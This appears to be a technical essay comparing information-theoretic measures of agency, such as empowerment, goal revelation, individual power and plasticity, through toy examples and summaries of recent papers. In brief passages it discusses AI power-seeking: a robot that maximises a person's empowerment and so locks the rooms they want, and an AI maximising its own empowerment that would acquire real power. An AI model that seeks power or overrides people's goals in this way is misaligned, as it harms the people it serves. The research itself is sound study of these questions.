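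Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment when a perfectly rational agent makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. For the lamp that ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, individual power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits and empowerment is 0.53 bits. The inequality doesn't imply that more empowerment comes with more individual power, because it can still hold when one rises and the other falls.

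### From attained goals up to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal G and the states S₁ to S_T that follow, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

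B ≤ I(G ; S₁…S_T) ≤ I(A₁…A_T → S₁…S_T) ≤ empowerment

B is a lower bound calculated from individual power. The second quantity is goal revelation, and the third is the directed information from the person's actions to the states. Empowerment here means the closed-loop version, which counts whole paths and is the most generous.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and the person's actual behaviour is one of the candidates. The middle one holds because a goal can affect the world only through actions. The exact relation is

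I(A → S) = I(G ; S) + I(A → S | G)

where the last term is the influence of actions on states that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of random exploration. It can't be negative, and it is zero for someone who pursues each goal without any randomness. The proof needs directed information because people respond to what they see, and ordinary mutual information would count that response as influence, as it did for the agent that raised a hand to match a coin toss.

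The first inequality uses an observer who guesses the goal by checking which goal the path has met. If people attain their goals often, the guess is often right. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how uncertain an observer with a given error rate can be. With N equally likely goals and an error rate of at most e = 1 − 2^I/N, this gives

B = log₂ N + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) − e log₂(N − 1)

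or zero when e is larger than (N − 1)/N, the error rate of a random guess. If there are four goals and the person attains each with probability 0.9, the floor is 1.37 bits with ζ = 1. This floor needs goals that exclude each other and that nobody has met at the start. If the person could meet several on one path, only the first counts.

So the ability to reach many goals guarantees influence. An agent that can reach any of N goals with certainty must have empowerment of at least log₂ N bits. The chain also limits what an agent with little empowerment can do. With 1 bit, an agent can attain four mutually exclusive goals at most about 81% of the time on average.

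The paper is about human power, with a robot as part of the environment, but the proof doesn't require the agent to be human. It also holds for an AI system with goals, provided that everyone else reacts only to the current state and can't act directly on knowledge of the system's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, carried out the derivations and wrote the code while one of them directed the work. The proof is short and uses standard results, so readers can check it.

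For goals that overlap, they derive a second floor from two numbers that a company could estimate from records of how people use a system. P is how often people attain the goal they pursue, and K is how many of the N goals an average path meets, intended or not:

I(G ; S₁…S_T) ≥ P log₂( P/(K/N) ) + (1 − P) log₂( (1 − P)/(1 − K/N) )

With N = 4, P = 0.9 and K = 1, the floor is again 1.37 bits. If P were 0 and K still 1, it would be 0.42 bits, because a system that reliably denies people what they want also reveals something about what they want. They recommend using the floor only for monitoring, since training a system on it would make the measurement unreliable.

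### The toggle board

More influence does not necessarily mean more ability to reach goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person in a hub with four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person has three steps and wants to enter one particular room. A robot can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both.

If the switches work, the person can flip one of seven or wait at each of the three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. None of these histories leads into a room. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

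| | Only the switches work | Only the doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Probability of entering the chosen room | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would lock the rooms. Adding switches and steps widens the gap without limit. Counting only endpoints does not change this, since the person can set the board to any of 64 positions in three steps (6 bits) but can reach only five places when the doors work (2.32 bits).

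Even if the person used the switches to signal which room they want, the robot in the example wouldn't open the door. The signal would also carry at most 2 bits, because there are only four goals.

POWER can produce the same ranking. If every combination of place and switch positions gets its own random reward, a far-sighted agent can choose among all 128 positions of the board, so its POWER is 128/129. With working doors, it has five places to settle and a POWER of 5/6. If rewards depend only on which room the agent is in, POWER is 1/2 with the board and 5/6 with the doors, so the doors rank higher. Averaging over goals helps only if the average leaves out goals that nobody has, such as wanting a particular arrangement of switches.

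The example applies to any agent with goals. An AI system that maximises its own empowerment might choose a position where it controls many details that don't matter to anyone, including itself. This is some comfort for those who worry about power-seeking, but the same system would also acquire any real power that came with more distinguishable effects.

### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation would give the right answer on the toggle board, because the board reveals nothing about which room the person wants. However, it doesn't distinguish a working interface from one that always gives people the wrong thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two goals. With the working interface, the person gets what they want nine times in ten, and failures reveal nothing about the goal. Someone then rewires the interface to swap the results of the two requests. Goal revelation stays at 0.9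 bits, since an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome. But the probability of getting the desired result falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor B falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Any measure that ignores which outcome satisfies which goal has this problem, including empowerment, which doesn't depend on goals.

The result depends on the person continuing to press the old button. Someone who discovered the swap could press the other one and succeed nine times in ten again. The scrambling doesn't change POWER, which assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. The example therefore applies to AI agents only when they don't know how their actions work, or can't learn it in time. Individual power would treat the encrypted keyboard that caused trouble for Cannell in the same way. If the typist is modelled as not knowing which keys lead where, their capability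 for almost every goal is tiny, however large the channel capacity.

### How often the measures agree

These examples are extreme on purpose. To test ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, the agent makes one choice among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the agent always takes the action most likely to achieve its goal.

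The order of the chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The agent could have revealed up to 2.32 bits, the entropy of five equally likely goals. Nearly all of the shortfall came from actions with uncertain outcomes. Another 0.14 bits was lost because two goals had the same best action in a third of the states.

Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of the environments. That is far above the 2% expected from a random pick among 50 states, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. Goal revelation and the floor had the same top state in 41.8%. Even when they differed, the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

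The agreement between empowerment and the floor is the most useful measure of whether more influence means more ability to reach goals, because the floor ranks states in the same order as individual power in these environments. The average rank correlation between empowerment and the floor was 0.58, which means that they ordered about 79% of pairs of states the same way.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the measures treat uncertainty. Suppose one switch fails one time in four in either position, and another always turns the lamp off on request but turns it on only half the time. With ζ = 1, the value in the simulation, both switches give 0.58 bits of individual power, and both have a POWER of 7/12 if the lamp then stays as it is. Empowerment is 0.19 bits for the first switch and 0.32 for the second, because with the second switch a lit lamp shows for certain which action the agent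 took. With ζ = 2, individual power also ranks the second switch higher, so some of the disagreement in the simulation might disappear under the exponent Heitzig and Potham recommend.

As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, their simulation favours agreement between empowerment and revelation. Every outcome is a goal, so the agent has no influence over things that don't matter, and nothing is scrambled. The rank correlation between the two measures fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A realistic environment has far more outcomes and actions, and most of its details are irrelevant to anyone's goals.

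### Who writes the list of goals

Individual power avoids the toggle board's problem only because the list of goals leaves out the switch positions. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that having someone write this list leaves room for mistakes and manipulation, for instance if it includes many more variations of some goals than of others. Suppose a list contains "see a doctor", "find work" and "leave town" as one goal each, along with a thousand goals of painting a wall, each in a different shade. Someone who can achieve only the first three has 1.58 bits of individual power, while someone who can only paint has almost 10. Thorstad's Dreamland example raised the same difficulty for the power theorems, where splitting one harmless outcome into many states changed which option most goals favoured. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising the measure could exploit the choice of goals,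 and say that a companion paper will address this.

Heitzig and Potham's own suggestion is to drop the separate list and treat every state that the agent could reach as a goal. Where several routes lead to the same state, each route counts separately, and individual power follows a recursion:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ p(s′)^ζ 2^I(s′)

where the sum is over possible next states s′, and p(s′) is the probability of getting there when trying to. This handles the traveller's flights better than a list of single places, which would give both networks the same score. If we ignore delay, the network with two routes now counts five goals and the one with four routes counts seven.

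But the recursion also reverses the ranking at the fork. With places as goals, the hall scores higher than the first room because it gives access to more places. With routes as goals and three steps left, the first room has 15 and the hall at most 13, so the first room scores higher. On the toggle board, every sequence of switch positions becomes a goal again. If delay is ignored, the board scores over 9 bits and the working doors under 5, so a robot that followed this version would lock the rooms after all.

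The other option they mention is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and to update the weights as the AI learns. That would give the switches almost no weight, but it would also require the AI to learn what people want, which Cannell had hoped empowerment would make unnecessary.

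## Does learning about the world increase control over it?

Someone who knows what each menu option does can reach more goals than someone who has to guess. The definition of empowerment doesn't obviously account for this difference. As *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out, it treats the channel from actions to observations as fixed. But an agent that is still learning doesn't know which channel it has, so it has to calculate its empowerment using an average over the channels it considers possible, and that average changes as it learns.

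Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) point out in *From Curiosity to Competence* that an agent needs a model of its world's dynamics to compute empowerment, and that seeking information gain is meant to improve this model. Learning could therefore lead to control, but how much control the agent gains depends on what it learns.

### One reading shared between control and learning

Let θ be an unknown feature of the world, A an action that the agent chooses independently of θ, and O the next observation. The chain rule of mutual information splits what A and θ together tell about O into two parts:

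I(A, θ ; O) = I(A ; O) + I(θ ; O | A)

I(A ; O) measures control, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading when θ is unknown. Its maximum over all ways of choosing the action is the agent's one-step empowerment according to its own beliefs. I(θ ; O | A) measures learning, which is the information gained about θ, averaged over the agent's choice of action. Control and learning share a total of H(O) − H(O | A, θ), the unpredictability of the reading minus the noise that would remain for someone who knew both the action and θ. If the reading is a lamp that is either on or off, this total is at most 1 bit.

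Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the lamp lights when the switch is up or when it is down, and thinks both equally likely. It can't predict what either position will do, so its control is 0 bits. The first press reveals the wiring, so the agent learns 1 bit. On the next press, it has 1 bit of control and learns nothing. If the agent starts with some idea of the wiring, it has some control on the first press and also learns something.

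| Probability the agent gives to the likelier wiring | Control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The control values are the same as for a switch with known wiring that fails half the time, a quarter of the time, a tenth of the time, or never. For a single press, not knowing the wiring reduces the agent's control as much as an unreliable switch would. But the agent can learn the wiring through experience, which wouldn't make an unreliable switch fail less often.

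Learning and control compete only within a single reading. If the agent presses the switch T times and every reading counts, it gets 1 bit of learning and T − 1 bits of control, which together use all T bits the lamp can supply. Empowerment as defined in 2005 doesn't capture this benefit, since an agent that commits to two presses in advance scores 0 bits.

### Knowledge that adds to control

Now suppose the unknown feature is whether it's raining, the reading comes from a rain gauge, and no action affects the gauge. One look gives 1 bit of learning, but control is 0 bits both before and after.

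Applying the chain rule in the other order shows what separates the gauge from the switch:

I(A, θ ; O) = I(θ ; O) + I(A ; O | θ)

Here I(A ; O | θ) is the control that the agent would have if it knew θ, averaged over the possible values of θ. Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives

I(A ; O | θ) − I(A ; O) = I(θ ; O | A) − I(θ ; O)

The left side is the control that knowing θ would add. The right side is how much more the reading reveals about θ to someone who knows the agent's action than to someone who doesn't. So, for a fixed way of choosing actions, knowing θ adds control exactly to the extent that knowing the action helps an observer interpret the reading. A lit lamp reveals everything about the wiring to someone who knows the position of the switch and nothing to someone who doesn't, so the difference is 1 bit. Water in the gauge means rain whatever the agent did, so the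 difference is 0.

The difference can't be negative, because knowing an action that is independent of θ can only add to what the reading reveals about θ. Information theorists express this by saying that mutual information is convex in the channel. Let W_θ be the channel that the agent would have for a given θ, w(θ) the probability that it gives to that θ, and I(p, W) the information that passes through channel W when the agent chooses actions with probabilities p. Before learning θ, the agent calculates with the average channel Σ w(θ) W_θ. If p is the best distribution for that average channel, then

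empowerment before = I(p, Σ w(θ) W_θ) ≤ Σ w(θ) I(p, W_θ) ≤ expected empowerment after

The left inequality is the convexity property. The right one holds because an agent that knows θ could keep using p or switch to something better. The same argument covers partial evidence about θ, since the agent's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence average out to its current beliefs. Free knowledge therefore never lowers expected empowerment under the agent's own model.

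"Expected" matters here because a particular piece of news can lower empowerment. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and the agent can take an umbrella or leave it, then senses whether it gets wet. It always stays dry with the umbrella and gets wet half the time without it, which gives 0.32 bits of empowerment. If a forecast tells the agent whether it will rain, its empowerment is 1 bit on a rainy day and 0 on a dry one, an average of 0.5. So learning about the weather can increase control on average, provided the agent's sensor reading depends on both the weather and its action. On a dry day, though, the forecast lowers empowerment from 0.32 bits to 0, because the agent learns that its choice makes no difference.

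For learning to increase an agent's control, it also must not use up what the agent needs to act on the knowledge. An agent that strikes its only match to find out whether it works learns the answer but no longer has a match to use.

Knowledge can also increase empowerment by showing that a neglected action is useful. Suppose the lamp that ends up in the wrong state one time in ten also has a button, which is equally likely to be one that always lights the lamp or one that lights it half the time. Averaged over the two possibilities, the button lights the lamp three times in four, compared with nine in ten for the switch, so the best distribution over actions never uses the button and empowerment stays at 0.53 bits. If the agent learns that the button always works, empowerment rises to 0.76 bits. If it learns otherwise, empowerment is still 0.53 bits, so the expected empowerment after learning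 is 0.65 bits.

These results use probabilities from the agent's beliefs. Someone who knew the wiring all along would calculate 1 bit of empowerment both before and after the first press, because the lamp responds equally well to the switch both times. Once the agent learns which position lights the lamp, it can get the result it wants, and Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power rises from 0 bits to 1 (with ζ = 1 and two goals, on and off).

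Learning what actions do is therefore much more useful for control than learning facts in general. In *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (Loxley and Sommer, 2025), an agent learns this by exploring where it predicts it will gain the most information about how the environment responds to its actions. This produces reliable estimates of the dynamics.

Csaky (2026), in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that for any n, there is a world where an agent perfectly identifies an n-bit secret but has no empowerment, and for any m, there is one where it has m bits of empowerment but learns nothing. Control can depend on knowledge, but it can also substitute for it. Csaky describes an agent that predicts perfectly without learning, by overwriting what it has to predict. For example, an agent that has to say what is on a blackboard could read it, or could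 wipe it and write its own message. Reading takes enough memory to hold the message, while overwriting takes enough control to set every part of it.

### Plasticity and its trade-off with empowerment

Abel and colleagues proved a different trade-off, between influencing the world and being influenced by it. They define the plasticity of an agent λ, relative to a set of environments ℰ, as

P(λ, ℰ) = max I(O → A), over all environments e in ℰ

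where I(O → A) is the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one that follows a fixed plan regardless of what it sees.

The central result of "Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" is that plasticity, how much an agent's observations can influence its actions, mirrors empowerment, how much its actions can influence its observations. The paper defines an agent as a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into the next action, and an environment as a rule that turns such a history into the next observation. Swapping the names of actions and observations turns either one into the other, so an agent's plasticity in a particular environment equals that environment's empowerment over the agent, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play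 poker, each player's actions are the other's observations, and Alice's influence on Bob's play is Bob's plasticity. An agent has zero empowerment in an environment that ignores everything it does, however capable the agent is.

The trade-off follows because the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the two sequences, which can't exceed the entropy of either one. For a period of n steps, this gives

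empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ min(number of actions, number of observations)

The bound that Abel and colleagues give for the sum of plasticity and empowerment counts one step too few. For a single press of a working lamp switch, it would give 0 bits, although the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. The corrected bound is tight. For example, if an environment produces random symbols and the agent copies each one, plasticity equals the bound and empowerment is zero.

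Csaky derives a similar limit from the interface between agent and world. If everything that links actions to observations passes through an interface with at most b bits of entropy, the information flowing in the two directions adds up to at most b bits. Easy control can use up the capacity of a narrow interface and leave little for evidence.

Empowerment in this bound is the influence an agent actually exerts, not its capacity, which is the most influence it could exert. For example, an agent might watch a series of coin tosses and set a reliable lamp to match each one. Its empowerment here is zero, because anyone who saw the coin can already predict the lamp, but its capacity is still 1 bit per step. The bound therefore limits what an agent does in a given period, and its position could still offer plenty of both evidence and possible control.

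Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only the light in its current room. In the leftmost room, a fair coin decides whether the light is on. The lever has more influence over the light in each room to the right, until in the last room the mouse controls it completely. In their description, the coin also sets the light whenever the mouse leaves the lever alone. That would limit the last room to 0.32 bits of empowerment per step, so the table assumes a lever with separate on and off positions. With five rooms, the single bit in each reading of the light divides as follows.

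| Room | Chance that the light obeys the lever | Control | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (far left) | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 5 (far right) | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The mouse can respond to the part left to chance, so plasticity can be highest at the far left, while empowerment is highest at the far right. The mouse learns nothing in any of the rooms because it knows the coin is fair, so this is not the same division between control and learning as in the switch example. It can learn only if it is unsure about the coin. If the coin might be either fair or always on, the first reading at the far left teaches the mouse as much as the first flip of the coin that might be two-headed, and the first reading at the far right teaches it nothing. Abel and colleagues describe a version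 in which the coin's bias drifts over time, and the mouse at the far right prevents itself from learning about the drift.

### Why plasticity is not learning

Plasticity can be higher or lower than information gain. Every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. For example, the switch with unknown wiring has two possible wirings, both deterministic, so plasticity is zero in each, and so is the maximum over the two. But the agent learns 1 bit from its first press and may use it for the rest of its life.

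Abel and colleagues say this result seems puzzling at first, but explain that a deterministic environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the agent has nothing to respond to. They suggest measuring how observations influence the agent's beliefs or memory instead of its actions, since a deterministic world can look random to an agent that forgets. This isn't enough by itself, because if neither the agent nor the environment involves chance, the whole history is fixed and no part of it carries information about any other part. A measure of learning needs probabilities that represent the agent's ignorance, such as the even odds it gives to the two wirings. Information gain has them because it starts from the agent's beliefs about θ.

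An agent can also be highly plastic without learning anything. Lucas and Precup tested this in a small grid with two rooms. In one room, every action moves the agent to a random cell of that room, while in the other the agent moves wherever it chooses. When the agent follows the most plastic policy, which their algorithm computes, it heads for the random room. It receives the exact probabilities of every move in advance, so it has nothing to learn in either room. In their model with two states and two actions, the most plastic policy has about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.

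For plasticity, the channel runs from observations to actions, so the policy itself is the channel. The agent can choose its policy, though it can't choose how a lamp is wired. Lucas and Precup use the convexity property to show that a deterministic policy is always among the best for plasticity, because randomising can only weaken the link between what the agent sees and what it does.

An agent can also learn without reacting. Someone who reads the rain gauge every day but never changes what they do learns about the weather and has no plasticity. High plasticity may only mean that the agent is reactive, so *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) recommends reporting it together with a direct measure of learning, such as how much the agent's parameters change or how many learning updates it makes.

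### The claim that causal knowledge and empowerment raise each other

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue for a much closer link between learning and control than the chain rule supports. They write that agents who learn an accurate causal model "will necessarily increase their empowerment", and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model. Their argument starts from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. An agent with high empowerment has found relations in which changing its action reliably changes the outcome, so on this account looking for such relations is nearly the same as looking for causes. *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes the weaker claim that, in artificial agents, causal understanding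 can improve control and greater empowerment can help causal reasoning.

The word "necessarily" is too strong. Yiu and colleagues give the example that the moon causes the tides, which they take to mean that moving the moon would change the tides. Nobody can move the moon, so someone who learns this has a better causal model but no more influence over the tides. They would probably reply that such knowledge is useful elsewhere, since sailors who understand tides can choose when to leave harbour. That is often true, as the umbrella example shows, but it depends on the agent having some action whose result varies with the tide.

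Learning a more accurate model can reduce the empowerment an agent calculates. Suppose someone is certain that a button at a crossing changes the traffic lights, then discovers that it was never connected. Their estimate of their control falls from 1 bit to 0. This doesn't contradict the convexity result, because they had given the discovery zero probability.

The claim that increasing empowerment improves an agent's model of the world fails more often. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that moves from the wall to the centre raises its two-step empowerment without learning anything. If an agent has not tried the switch but assumes that "up" lights the lamp, it will calculate 1 bit of empowerment and be wrong half the time. Yiu and colleagues themselves observe that people can gain control by changing the world to suit them, as engineers do when they build a car with a pedal.

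Seeking control leads to learning when the agent needs the knowledge for later control. Suppose an agent can spend T steps on one of two lamps. The first has an on/off switch that the agent understands. The second has four colours and a four-position dial, but the agent doesn't know the dial's rotation until its first turn, which reveals how all four positions work. If empowerment counts the lamp's state at every step, the switch gives T bits of control. The dial gives none on the first step, because the agent can't yet choose the colour, and 2 bits on each later step, for a total of 2(T − 1). An agent that maximises empowerment over all T steps therefore prefers the dial when T is more than 2, and learns its rotation by using it. An agent that looks only one step ahead prefers the switch and never learns how the dial works.

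Mantiuk and colleagues found a similar result in simulations on a grid with walls, lava and slippery ice. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed in its starting position, while one rewarded for information gain discovered the most states. The empowerment agent probably stayed put because of the formula it used to estimate the dynamics. Before the agent has tried an action, the formula gives every outcome the same probability, so all untried actions look alike and an unexplored place scores 0 bits. The agent therefore estimates that it has control only in places where it has already learned what its actions do.

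Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 exploration objectives by letting agents explore without a task and then testing how well the resulting world models supported new tasks. Curiosity objectives, which reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, did best overall. Many of the objectives that reward control, a group that includes empowerment and skill discovery, beat random exploration on movement tasks where the agents sensed their bodies directly. But many gave no benefit in a game of gathering and crafting that the agents perceived through images. Keller and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty is estimating mutual information from images, so the poor results in the game may come more from the estimators than from the aim of gaining control.

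### The star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested their idea on people with a computer game about an elf's workshop. Study 1 had 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched a narrator put stars into three machines, each with slots of different sizes. The machine Yiu and colleagues call "controllable" always produced the same size of star, whichever slot the narrator used. The "variable" machine produced sizes at random. In the "controllable and variable" machine, a bigger slot produced a bigger star. The first two machines give 0 bits of empowerment because the choice of slot doesn't affect the odds of any result. The third gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

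Participants then had to make things they hadn't seen the machines produce.

| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small star, from a new slot | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Nine hats of three sizes | 56% | 87% | 8% to 42%, depending on the hat |
| Bright light bulb, if the constant machine made large stars | 72% | 77% | 42% |
| Bright light bulb, if the constant machine made medium stars | 58% | 70% | 8% |
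| Dim light bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |

Even children could work out from 27 examples how the slots affected size, and apply the pattern to new objects and to brightness. This supports the idea that a causal model makes people better able to get what they want. It's weaker evidence that people seek empowerment, because the tasks specified which result to produce. In most tasks only one machine could reliably produce that result, so anyone trying to follow the instructions would have chosen it.

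The researchers also asked participants which machine they would keep for work, "to make new things", and which for play. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the controllable and variable machine. (The paper also reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine, which is impossible alongside the 75% and is probably a misprint for 6.67%.) A built-in drive for empowerment should show most clearly in play, because there is no task to explain the choice. For play, 59% of the adults still chose the controllable and variable machine, but the children's choices were spread evenly over the three machines, with 31% choosing that one.

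In Study 2, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines themselves. The slot determined the star's brightness on one machine and its size on the other, while the other feature varied at random. When asked to make an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults chose the right slot out of eight. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size. For making things brighter, 71% and 88% chose the one that controlled brightness. Participants could therefore tell a feature they controlled from one that varied at random. The goal they were given can explain why they switched between machines, but empowerment can't, because both machines give 1.58 bits of it.

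Neither study tested whether seeking control improves a causal model. Participants in Study 1 only watched, and those in Study 2 had to use 18 stars with no more than three in any slot, so that everyone saw the same amount of evidence. Nobody could get a better model by exploring more to gain control, or a worse one by exploring less.

The infant experiments that Yiu and colleagues cite come closer. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies as young as three months learned to kick, and a 2023 study found that they alternate between kicking and keeping still. Keeping still gives up some movement of the mobile, but it shows whether the mobile would have moved anyway. An agent that wanted only information would do the same until it was sure that the ribbon worked. In related experiments, though, babies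 kept acting after they had mostly stopped watching the results, glancing only briefly to check that their action had worked. They had little information left to gain, so their persistence fits a desire for control better.

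## Does staying able to learn amount to keeping options open?

The babies who kept kicking had little left to learn, so an agent that wanted only information would probably have stopped. Whether such an agent would keep its other options open depends on how much it values what it could learn later.

### What an agent can still learn

Statisticians who plan a series of experiments face the same problem as a curious agent. They choose an experiment, see the result, update their beliefs and choose again. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (Huan and Marzouk, 2016) formulates this as a dynamic program, which is solved by working backwards from the last step. Its state combines a belief state, which is the current probability distribution over the unknown θ, and a physical state, which is everything else that matters to the choice, such as the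 position of a movable sensor.

Future learnability is the largest expected information gain that an agent can still obtain within T steps, from physical state s and with belief b:

L_T(s, b) = maxₐ { I(θ ; O | s, b, a) + E[ L_{T−1}(s′, b′) ] }, with L₀ = 0

Here s′ and b′ are the physical state and the belief after action a and observation O. The first term is the information gain from the next observation, and the second is what the agent can expect to learn after that. Huan and Marzouk instead give the whole reward at the end, as the divergence between the final belief and the first one. The expected total is the same because information gains add up across steps. The knowledge-seeking agents in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* maximise a quantity of this kind up to a fixed step.

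A one-step learner keeps only the first term. It takes the action that gives it the most information immediately, which statisticians call greedy or myopic design. Because it gives later options no weight, it would choose a room that yields 0.01 bits now and then locks forever over a library that opens tomorrow.

Batch design is another simplification, in which the experimenter fixes every experiment in advance, just as the open-loop agent commits to all its actions. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) treats greedy and batch design as special cases of the full sequential problem. The full problem is rarely practical to solve. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) reports that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five actions and two possible readings at each step, ten steps allow ten billion histories.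 Practical methods therefore look only a few steps ahead, and an agent built on them ignores options that become useful only after that.

Future learnability can also be used to score states, as empowerment is. Suppose an agent has eight sealed envelopes, each containing one unknown bit, and always looks at least eight steps ahead. Its learnability is 8 bits, and opening an envelope lowers it to 7. An agent that tried to keep this score high would leave every envelope sealed, just as an empowerment maximiser sits at the centre of the corridor without using its influence. From here on, a learner means an agent that carries out the plan that achieves the maximum, and so opens the envelopes.

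### The easy half

Suppose that for every plan available in state s, some plan available in state s′ produces the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the value of θ. Then an agent can learn at least as much from s′ as from s, because in s′ it can match the best plan available in s.

This proof works for any objective that depends only on what a plan leads to, including seeing as many red lights as possible or learning as little as possible. That is why Tarsney's result about larger sets of lotteries holds for every utility function. So the argument shows that extra options never hurt a learner, but not that learners have any special reason to want them. Extra options help a learner only if some of them teach it something.

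### The workshop and the observatory

A state with more learning does not always have more options, as a choice between two rooms shows. Once the agent enters either room, it can never leave. The workshop has a machine with a dial, and each of its eight settings makes a different object. The agent already knows which setting makes which object. The observatory has a single button, and each press shows a new patch of sky that is equally likely to contain a star or not.

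| Over T steps | Workshop | Observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint empowerment | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Trajectory empowerment | 3T bits | 0 bits |
| POWER | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| Future learnability | 0 bits | T bits |

The POWER of the observatory is 1/2 because the agent has only one action there, so it gets an average reward under any goal. A learner chooses the observatory at every horizon, although doing so means giving up all control. It would make the same choice even if each press yielded only a hundredth of a bit of information.

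The result can hold even when the workshop is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent doesn't know which setting makes which object, and all 8! arrangements are equally likely. It then has 15.3 bits to learn, and it gets them all in seven tries (3 bits from the first, 2.81 from the second, and so on). A learner with fifteen steps or fewer now prefers the workshop. With sixteen or more, it goes to the observatory, although seven steps in the workshop would have given it complete control of the machine.

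Causal entropic forces also count variety that the agent doesn't control, so the observatory scores T bits, compared with 3T for the workshop. But it would score the same T bits if the screen showed random noise.

### A test that destroys the sample

A learner can also have a reason to destroy its own options. Suppose it has one rock sample and two tests. Grinding the rock reveals three unknown bits at once and leaves nothing to study. Scanning it reveals one new bit per step, for as many steps as the learner has, and leaves the rock intact.

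If the agent must pick one method at the start, grinding gives 3 bits and scanning gives T bits over T steps. The two tie at three steps, and scanning gives more from four steps on. A learner that looks only one step ahead always grinds.

If the agent can switch between methods, and the two tests reveal different bits, the choice flips earlier. The best plan is then to scan on every step except the last, and grind the rock on that one.

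| Steps available | Grind at once | Scan only | Scan, then grind at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 2 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| 4 | 3 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| 10 | 3 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |

With two or more steps, the learner keeps the rock until the last step because the option will be worth 3 bits then. At that step it uses the option up. An empowerment maximiser that always looks the same distance ahead has no last step.

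A learner with no final step behaves differently again. Suppose each later bit counts γ times as much as the one before it. Scanning forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ) bits. If γ is above two thirds, this is more than 3 bits, and the learner never grinds the rock because waiting one more step always looks better. If γ is below two thirds, it grinds the rock at once.

### When early results decide what to test next

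In these examples, the agent can plan everything in advance. Options matter much more to a learner that can't, because an early result determines which later experiment is worth doing.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, analyse a case of this kind. A doctor wants to identify a disease Θ. Which tests are informative depends on a context C that is unrelated to the disease, and a separate test reveals the context. That test has zero immediate gain, since I(Θ ; C) = 0, so a one-step learner never chooses it while any disease test offers something. Over two steps, its value is

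γ E_C [ max I(Θ ; Y_x | C) ], over the tests x that suit context C

where Y_x is the result of test x. This is above zero whenever every context has at least one useful test.

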